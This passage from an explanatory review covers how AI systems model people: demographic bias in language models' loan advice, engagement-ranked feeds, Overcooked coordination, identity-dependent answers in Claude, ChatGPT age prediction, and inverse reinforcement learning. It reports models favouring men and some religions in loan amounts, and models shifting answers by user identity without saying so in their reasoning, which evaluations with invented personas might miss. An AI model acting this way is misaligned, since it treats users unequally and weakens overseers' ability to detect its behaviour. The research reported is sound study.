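Competence and integrity usually mattered more than benevolence to both models and people. When GPT-5 chose the length of a trip, an extra point of competence lengthened it about twice as much as an extra point of integrity or benevolence. In the loan scenario, most models lent less to a kinder friend when competence and integrity were equal. People's answers leaned the same way but varied too much to confirm the pattern.

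Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' trust follows the three traits more rigidly than people's does. The table supports this for loans, donations and babysitting, but not for the manager or the trip instructor, where people's correlations were about as high as the models'. People's low correlations for money are also hard to interpret, because people differ in how much they can afford to give, whereas each model is one system answering many times. If everyone weighed the traits exactly as GPT-5 does but started from a different budget, their correlation would still be lower.

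People who rated someone as competent also tended to rate them as kind and honest, while the models' ratings of the three traits were less closely linked. A competent but cold applicant might therefore do better with a person, because a good impression of their competence could raise the other two ratings.

The effects of gender, religion and age are more worrying. In the loan scenario, most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman. A Jewish friend got between $2,000 and $14,000 more than a Christian one, depending on the model. In the donation scenario, a 60-year-old got up to $1,700 more than a 20-year-old. The descriptions didn't otherwise differ between these groups, so nothing the friend had done could explain the gaps.

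These effects were mostly small outside the two money scenarios, though one Gemini model trusted a 60-year-old trip instructor less than a 20-year-old one. People showed weaker and less consistent effects, but the survey had only 200 participants per scenario and could easily have missed moderate effects.

The study shows that a model's view of a group can change the loan amount it recommends for an individual, even when it has plenty of information about that individual. All the evidence comes from simulations and a survey. Nobody lent any money, so there is no record of who repaid, and the study can't show which amounts were right.

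### Treating clicks as wishes

Social media platforms choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. This assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

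Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, such as a post or video, there is a probability p that the impulsive part is hooked and moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective part decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and every item costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

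session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those they saw after they had had enough. Let q be 0.9, v be 2 and W be 1, so the user wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down.

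| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Average items seen | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the user expects visiting to leave them worse off and stops coming. A platform that tracks only session length would see it double and then drop to zero without warning.

If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.95 and leaving p at 0, the average session would also have reached 20 items, but the net benefit would have been 20. The platform therefore can't tell from session length whether a user gets a great deal from it or nothing.

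The assumption does no harm when p is 0, because the user then stays only as long as they want to. Some pull can be good for the user if the content that hooks people is also better. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is best off with p at about 0.68, which gives sessions of 12 items and a net benefit of 14.7. A platform that aimed for the longest sessions would extend them to nearly 30 items, where the net benefit is again 0.

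In this theory, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It harms them because its model of people is wrong, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues report an audit of Twitter from February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants judged both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

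The table shows how much the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the latest tweets, measured in standard deviations among the latest tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that the political tweets expressed | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
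| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer, which the revealed-preference assumption treats as evidence that they preferred it. When asked, users said they preferred the algorithm's selection only slightly overall, and they did not prefer its political tweets. The assumption was therefore most misleading for political tweets, where the algorithm also added the most anger.

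Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that users said they most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as the algorithm's feed did. Asking people what they want corrects one error about them, but it doesn't guarantee a feed that is better for society. The result might have differed with more tweets to choose from, since the algorithm had already picked half of the pool for engagement.

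The audit covered one platform at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general. It also didn't test for lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on their hostility to the other side.

### Working alongside a person

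When a system works with a partner, a wrong prediction can harm both of them. A wrong prediction can matter less in competition. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a system with an unbeatable strategy doesn't need to know how its opponent thinks. It does need to know how others think when there are more than two players, as in the guessing game, where the equilibrium answer of 0 lost to ordinary guesses. The same is true in cooperation, where the best move depends on what the partner does next.

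Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) demonstrated how wrong expectations about people can make an AI coordinate badly with them in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by delivering soup. AI agents that learned by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with partners who played like people. Two copies can settle on a routine, such as always passing each other on the same side, and a human partner who doesn't know the routine gets in the way.

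Other agents trained with a program that imitated recordings of human players. When paired with real people, these agents did better than the self-trained agents, though by less than when paired with the imitation program. The self-trained agents had in effect assumed that every partner would behave as they did. Nobody had programmed that assumption into them; it came from training only with partners that did behave that way.

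Later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did without the recordings. They trained a varied group of agents and kept copies from different stages of training, so that some were clumsy and others skilled. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. When paired with people, the new agent scored higher than both the self-trained agents and those that had practised with a model that imitated people. People also preferred playing with it.

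These were laboratory experiments in a small game, but they suggest that a system can sometimes manage without an accurate model of people if it has learned to adapt to many kinds of partner. Language models that simulate people as too similar to one another would therefore probably be poor partners to train with.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

An AI assistant may know who its user is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's email address in the text that the model reads. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's identity changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to the user.

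Researchers gave Claude 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did four tasks. It estimated how likely it was to act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma, and its chance of solving a hard exam question. It also graded another answer and responded to borderline requests, such as one for the steps to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

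The average effects were small. Claude's two kinds of estimate were each about 1.5 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary people, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. Claude's chance of solving an exam question presumably doesn't depend on who asks, so if it gives two people different estimates, at least one is wrong. But an error of 1.5 percentage points would rarely change what anyone does.

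Claude treated some individuals noticeably differently. It was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantial help. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of requests from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about AI, and 13 points less likely to give her substantial help. The most extreme results among 280 people will be partly due to chance, but these differences are large enough to affect whether someone gets what they asked for.

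Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families to check whether the effect was specific to Claude. Twenty-two of the models were less confident about their own behaviour when she was the user, and for 16 the difference was statistically significant. In a full test of another model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th for the size of the effect, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first. People who work on AI safety stood out in both Claude and GLM-5.2, but they were not the same people.

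In the main experiment, Claude rarely referred to a recognisable user. An automated search found such references in 0.84% of its runs, though the search covered only summaries of its reasoning. In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

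This silence is not necessarily concealment. Claude's confidence about its own behaviour also fell when it answered without reasoning, so the identity probably affects the answer directly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited a small model's activations and likewise found that its refusals depend partly on the intentions it attributes to the user.

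These results come from laboratory tests in which the researchers supplied the identities, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful. But safety testers often invent the people and companies in their scenarios, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones, and reading the model's reasoning might not reveal it.

### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT openly acts on a belief about its users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The system can override the date of birth the user gave at signup.

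If OpenAI estimates that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, launched in August. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes reminders to take breaks and prompts that steer students who want a quick homework answer towards working through the problem.

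When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies its protections for minors. This makes sense if treating a teenager as an adult is worse than the reverse. If a designer considers it nine times as bad, the best rule is to apply the protections whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds 10%. But if the estimates are accurate, four in five accounts with a 20% chance belong to adults, and the rule restricts them all. Many adults may therefore be misclassified because of deliberate caution rather than a wrong estimate.

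ChatGPT's age detection has made mistakes in both directions. During the first rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate it would class about 12 million of them as adults.

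OpenAI notifies a user by email and in ChatGPT when a new estimate moves their account from the adult version to the teenage one. An adult can correct the mistake by choosing "Verify age" under Settings, Account, Age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage version's protections and stops predicting that account's age. OpenAI says it receives the person's date of birth or an age estimate but not the selfie or ID, which Persona deletes within seven days.

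In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a quick way to verify their age. By November, verification was not available for every account, according to its help page. Adults who had been moved out of the adult version by a new age estimate could verify at any time, but others had to check whether their account was eligible. A bug in the mobile apps was also showing the option to people who couldn't use it.

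When an AI system mistakes an adult for a teenager, verifying the adult's age corrects the system's belief about that person, but not necessarily about the next adult with similar habits. Verification doesn't help with the opposite mistake, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to report it.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, outside testers looked for that second mistake using accounts they had registered as belonging to adults. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*, the testers sent 982 prompts over a week, mentioning middle school, puberty and homework, and sometimes saying outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

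The chatbot's replies and the account's age category apparently come from separate processes, so the information in the conversation didn't change the decision. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns of use, but OpenAI had said it would choose the safer version when its information was incomplete. OpenAI disputed the assessment's accuracy in a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). It specifically objected that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active, which would affect the results on alerts to parents but not those on age prediction.

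## How does a wrong model of people distort what a system thinks they want?

Suppose an AI system orders food for an office and sees one employee take a snack on 80% of afternoons. If the system assumes noisy rationality, it can calculate a preference from that figure. Under the formula, the odds of taking the snack are exp(β × preference), where the preference is the value of snacking minus the value of abstaining. With β at 1,

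preference = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The system concludes that the employee prefers snacking by 1.39 units, and it keeps ordering snacks.

But the employee may be trying to give up snacking. Suppose they value abstaining 1 unit more than snacking, and the sight of the snack adds 2.39 units of temptation at the moment of choice. The net pull towards the snack is again 1.39 units, so they take it 80% of the time. The system has inferred the opposite of what the employee wants. Another year of data would only make it more confident, because the employee would still take the snack 80% of the time.

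The model's perfect fit to the data doesn't show that the person is noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that noisy rationality can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. One explanation that always works treats the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which is in effect how the system arrived at 1.39. If the person doesn't choose in a noisily rational way, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

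### Misjudging how carefully people choose

If the system had set β at 0.5, it would have inferred a preference of 2.77 units, twice as strong. That setting assumes a more erratic employee, who would take the snack so regularly only if the preference were stronger. The direction of the preference stays the same, but its strength matters when the system weighs it against something measured separately. If the snack's price is equivalent to 2 units, the system will buy it after inferring 2.77 but not after inferring 1.39.

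In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors a method can tolerate. Under their strict test, the inferred reward function must rank all *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, in the same order as the true one. A system that assumes noisy rationality passes despite a wrong β but fails with any other error. A system that assumes people choose perfectly fails with any error.

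The assumption of noisy rationality can be much less accurate if the system only needs to find the best policy. It works whenever the best action in each situation is also the one the person takes most often. An employee with half a unit of temptation would snack on 38% of afternoons, and the system would correctly infer that they would rather abstain. With 2.39 units of temptation, the employee would snack on most afternoons, and the system would get their preference wrong.

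These results assume unlimited data. When data are scarce, a wrong β can seriously mislead the system, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 unit less than the best one. If the system assumes a β of 1, the probability of that choice under the person's true reward function is at most 0.37. If it assumes a β of 10, the probability is at most 0.00005, so a single mistake can lead the system to nearly rule out the true reward function. Setting β too low mostly leaves the system less certain than it could be.

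Ghosal and colleagues also tried measuring β. They gave simulated people known goals, estimated β from 20 of their responses, and then inferred unknown goals from five more. The estimate gave better results than the default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who care mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. In a navigation task with seven real people, measuring β helped when they demonstrated routes with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

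### Measuring the two errors

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how error in the model of people relates to error in the inferred reward. They represent what a person wants as one or more numbers and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true numbers and the inferred ones. The employee's true preference for snacking is −1 and the inferred one is 1.39, so the squared error is 5.7.

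For the error in the model of people, they compare the person's real behaviour with what the model predicts for someone who has the same goals. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averages ln(real probability / predicted probability) over the person's real actions and is 0 when the two agree. A noisily rational person who preferred to abstain by 1 unit would snack on 27% of afternoons, but the employee does so on 80%. The divergence is therefore

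0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.27) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.73) = 0.61

When there are many situations, Hong and colleagues take either the largest divergence across all situations and possible goals, or the average across the situations the person actually faces, given their true goals.

Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem uses the stricter of these measures and applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, they show how to construct a person who stays within that limit but whose goals the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible.

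In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses settings on a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The system sees the person choose 1 and infers that they like high settings. In fact the person likes low settings, but irrationally overvalues a very narrow range around 1. They rarely choose from that range because it is so narrow, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the system's model of people predicts. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the system happened to observe and not the actions right next to them.

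Their optimistic theorem uses the average divergence:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It requires both the real person and the assumed model to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the possible rewards, must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

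The condition can fail even without a strange bias. In one example, a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing the person go up is evidence for both a low θ and a high one, so the system may settle on the wrong one.

The guarantee is also weak when c is small, which happens when behaviour hardly changes with the reward. Someone who takes the snack 99.9% of the time would behave almost the same way if they liked it twice as much.

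Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error. For a yes-or-no choice with β at 1, c can't exceed 0.25. The theorem guarantees the right direction for the employee's preference only if its bound on the expected squared error is below 1, which requires a divergence below 0.125. The actual divergence is about five times that.

### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues then tested whether more natural biases cause large errors. In three small grids, simulated people could settle for a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3. The system had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward was small whenever the divergence was small.

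The same result appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

Ten real people also played the game. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then shifted the system's model of people, step by step, from a near-perfect pilot towards this program. The error in the inferred position fell as the model came closer to how people flew.

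These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The system had to infer only one number in each test, and in the test with real people its model moved straight towards the correct model. Designers who add biases to a model one at a time may not approach the correct model so directly.

### Misjudging patience and consequences

A system also has to assume how much people care about the future. Economists and computer scientists often represent this with a *discount factor*. With a factor of 0.90, a reward one step away counts for 90% of what it would be worth now.

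Suppose a system sees a person go out for the evening and considers two explanations. In one, the evening is worth 1 unit and has no after-effects. In the other, the evening is worth 91 units, but the next morning is worth −100 units. The table shows the overall value of going out.

| Discount factor | No after-effects | Costly next morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 91 − 90 = 1 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 91 − 92 = −1 |

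If the system assumes a factor of 0.90, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so observation can't distinguish them. If the person's real factor is 0.92, they imply opposite advice about going out. The system could settle on the explanation with the bad morning, account for everything it has seen, and still be wrong about whether the person should go out. With larger numbers, a smaller mistake produces the same reversal. With 901 units for the evening and 1,000 for the morning, a real factor of 0.902 is enough.

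In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had expected in their 2022 paper that it would give one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If a system is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

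People with very different goals can also behave almost identically. Someone who takes the snack 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who takes it 49% of the time, but under noisy rationality the first slightly prefers the snack and the second slightly prefers to abstain. Confusing the two does little harm here, because neither person cares much. However, Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions with very small values doesn't restore the guarantee.

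All of these are worst-case results. A method that favoured small rewards would explain the evening out without a penalty in the morning, and would be right if people's reward functions are usually that simple. Skalse and Abate accept that one contrived pair of reward functions can break their guarantee. They suggest that limiting which reward functions the system considers might restore the guarantee, as long as the true one is included.

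Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion partly because they assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes pairs like the two explanations of the evening out. Under their assumptions, a smaller error in the discount factor guarantees a smaller limit on the error in the reward. But the limit can be very loose. With two actions and rewards no larger than 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.92 allows a divergence of up to 10, about 16 times the divergence in the snack example.

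Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely identify a single reward function, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring the error by squared distance. By that measure, preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close even though they lead to opposite actions, and preferences of 1 and 100 are far apart even though they lead to the same action. The second objection seems right for a system that will act on what it infers. Hong and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence that ordinary biases in simple tasks don't usually produce the worst case.

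### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but the shopper didn't notice it. A system that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

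The mistake arises because the noisy-rationality formula compares the chosen option with every alternative, including any the person never saw. Suppose the system starts by treating it as equally likely that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by 1.39 units or prefers the plain one by the same amount. With β at 1, one purchase of the flashy packet makes it 80% confident that they prefer the flashy packet, and five make it 99.9% confident. If the shopper only ever saw one packet, the five purchases are no evidence of which they prefer. The shopper might be perfectly rational, so a better account of human biases in judgement wouldn't fix this error.

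Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of the problem in four grids. In most cases the mistake didn't change which policy the system thought was best. They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the system is as likely to imagine extra options as to overlook real ones.

The results were worst when the person had options the system didn't know about, the system assumed options the person didn't have, and the best option overall was one of those the person didn't have. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option on the system's list, so the system's belief about what the person wants moves towards the opposite of what they actually want.

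In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, as people might because of its name. All of those routes were long or crossed lava. The system assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore inferred the wrong preferences and chose a poor route itself.

The system can sometimes tell that its list of a person's options is wrong, because the person does something that isn't on it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the system should then fall back on a safe default. The system can't detect the error this way when the list includes options the person didn't have.

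### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Biases can make people's goals easier to infer. A perfectly rational person who likes snacks would take one every afternoon, whether the preference was worth 0.1 units or 10. A noisily rational person would take one 52% of the time at 0.1 units and almost always at 10, so a system that knows β, which sets how noisy the choices are, can work out how strong the preference is.

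*Human irrationality* shows that systematic biases can also make people's behaviour more informative about what they want. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the system tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the system learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. This difference removed about half of the system's uncertainty about the reward function.

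The paper also tested a range of biases in 20 randomly generated environments. For every kind of bias except one based on loss aversion, some strength made people's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

All of this requires the system to have an accurate model of the person's bias. When the system assumed noisy rationality instead, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't thought about a larger one further away. A system that assumes people plan ahead will infer that the person doesn't value the larger reward much.

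The system's account of the bias doesn't have to be exact to help. In many of the simulations, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. In the snack example, if the system assumes 2 units of temptation instead of 2.39, it infers that the employee prefers to abstain by 0.61 units, which is too weak but in the right direction. If it assumes 1 unit, it infers a preference of 0.39 for snacking. That is closer to the truth than 1.39, but the system will still order the snacks.

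### Does better psychology give better inferences?

Outside very narrow domains, designers can't expect to remove every error from a model of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Designers can still reduce the error by building known biases into the model or by learning a model from data. The experiments by Hong and colleagues and in *Human irrationality* suggest that this usually helps.

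Adding a real bias to the model doesn't always help, because biases can offset each other. Suppose a second employee likes snacks by 1 unit and feels the same 2.39 units of temptation, but embarrassment about being seen eating subtracts 2.39 units. This employee snacks on 73% of afternoons, and a system that assumes only noisy rationality correctly infers a preference of 1 unit. If the designers add temptation to the model but not embarrassment, the system will infer that the employee prefers not to snack by 1.39 units, and it will stop ordering snacks for someone who likes them.

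This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' theorem, which is about how well a model predicts the behaviour of people whose goals are known. Adding temptation made those predictions worse, since the new model predicts that someone with this employee's goals will snack on 97% of afternoons. But designers can check such predictions only if they know what people want. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was, and Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for. In ordinary life, designers usually see only behaviour, and they can't separate goals from biases using behaviour alone.

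A system can also misjudge people's goals even when its model closely matches their behaviour. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, a model of noisy rationality could reproduce their behaviour almost exactly. The system still couldn't recover their goals reliably, because all the goals it considered fitted the behaviour about equally well.

Observing people in several environments can help with this kind of ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the environment in which to watch a person next. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that worked equally well across environments. If the person doesn't choose in the way the method assumes, its guarantees still hold, but with an added error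 proportional to how far the person falls short of the best behaviour. This is reassuring when lapses are small, but less so for the first employee, who would probably feel the same temptation in any office with snacks on the table.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully before using them, combining behaviour with other sources of information, and allowing for errors in the reward function when choosing actions. A system that followed this advice might ask the employees what they want, or suggest keeping the snacks in a cupboard. The cupboard would slightly inconvenience the employee who likes the snacks and spare the other from seeing them every afternoon.

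## Can a system learn people's biases from their behaviour alone?

Designers can't list every human bias in advance, so they might have the system infer the biases from behaviour. It would observe a person in many situations and search for a planner and a reward function that together reproduce what the person did. The designers wouldn't have to assume anything about noise, temptation or patience.

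Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a system can't learn people's biases from their behaviour alone, even with unlimited data. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer must split that behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person acts on it, biases included. Many different splits reproduce the behaviour perfectly but imply completely different wants.

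### One choice, four explanations

Take an employee who eats a snack every afternoon. The table gives four explanations of this choice.

| Explanation | What the employee wants (reward function) | How the employee chooses (planner) | What a helpful system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The snack is worth 1, no snack is worth 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Keep ordering snacks |
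| Indifferent | Both options are worth 0 | Takes the snack whatever the rewards are | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |
| Contrary | The snack is worth −1, no snack is worth 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Stop ordering snacks |
| Tempted | The snack is worth −1, no snack is worth 0 | Adds 2.39 to the snack for temptation, then takes the highest total | Stop ordering snacks |

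All four explanations predict the snack every time, so observing more afternoons wouldn't help to distinguish them. A friend might well suggest temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three explanations *degenerate*, and anyone can build them mechanically for any behaviour. The greedy one assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This implies that the person has never made a mistake, so if they missed a train, they wanted to miss it. The indifferent explanation treats all behaviour as habit, and the contrary one reverses both the greedy one's rewards and its assumption that the person seeks them.

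Any reward function can fit the employee's behaviour. If someone proposes that the employee's only goal is to own as many umbrellas as possible, that goal can be paired with a planner that produces the employee's behaviour whatever the rewards are. Watching the employee in more environments won't help, because the observer already knows what the employee would do in all of them. Whatever a system then does on the employee's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

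Researchers already explain the same behaviour in different ways. Suppose the employee takes the snack on only 80% of afternoons. Many economists assume that people always take what they want most at that moment, and that the variation comes from passing tastes nobody else can see. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the choice itself as partly random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard versions of the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. When the employee skips a snack, the economists' account implies that they didn't want it that day, while under the other account they may have wanted it and made a mistake.

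### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

Countless theories can fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

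Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the employee's behaviour in every situation is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also form such a program when combined with an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The greedy explanation can be built from the behaviour program plus two short pieces of code, one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program outputs and one that picks the action with the highest reward. If these two pieces take 100 bits in total, the greedy explanation is 1,000,100 bits long, at most 200 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

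An explanation that involves temptation has to specify which actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is, in every situation. Suppose this makes it 1,000 bits longer than the greedy explanation. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit, so the temptation explanation would start out as practically impossible. The employee's behaviour can't correct this, because both explanations fit it equally well.

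Even if the correct explanation of a person's behaviour were among the simplest, its opposite would be too. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise the total instead of maximising it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Both changes take little extra code, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

A system can therefore predict people's behaviour perfectly without identifying what they want. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

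Ordinary machine learning doesn't solve this problem, because it improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. The most accurate model of the employee predicts that the employee will take the snack every afternoon. To do better than the employee, a system needs information about which parts of the behaviour to leave out. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error is good enough for narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

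Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour has since worked in route-finding. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The project's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

### How strong is the argument?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, which would make the correct explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the highest of several numbers or reversing a sign. Ordinary languages can do this. Designing the special language would require already knowing the correct planner and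 reward function.

Small differences in the length of an explanation can still matter. If reversing the employee's goals took 10 extra bits, a preference for simplicity would favour the correct goals by 1,024 to 1. But in a language with a short command for finding the lowest number and a long one for finding the highest, the correct explanation could be the one that needs the extra bits.

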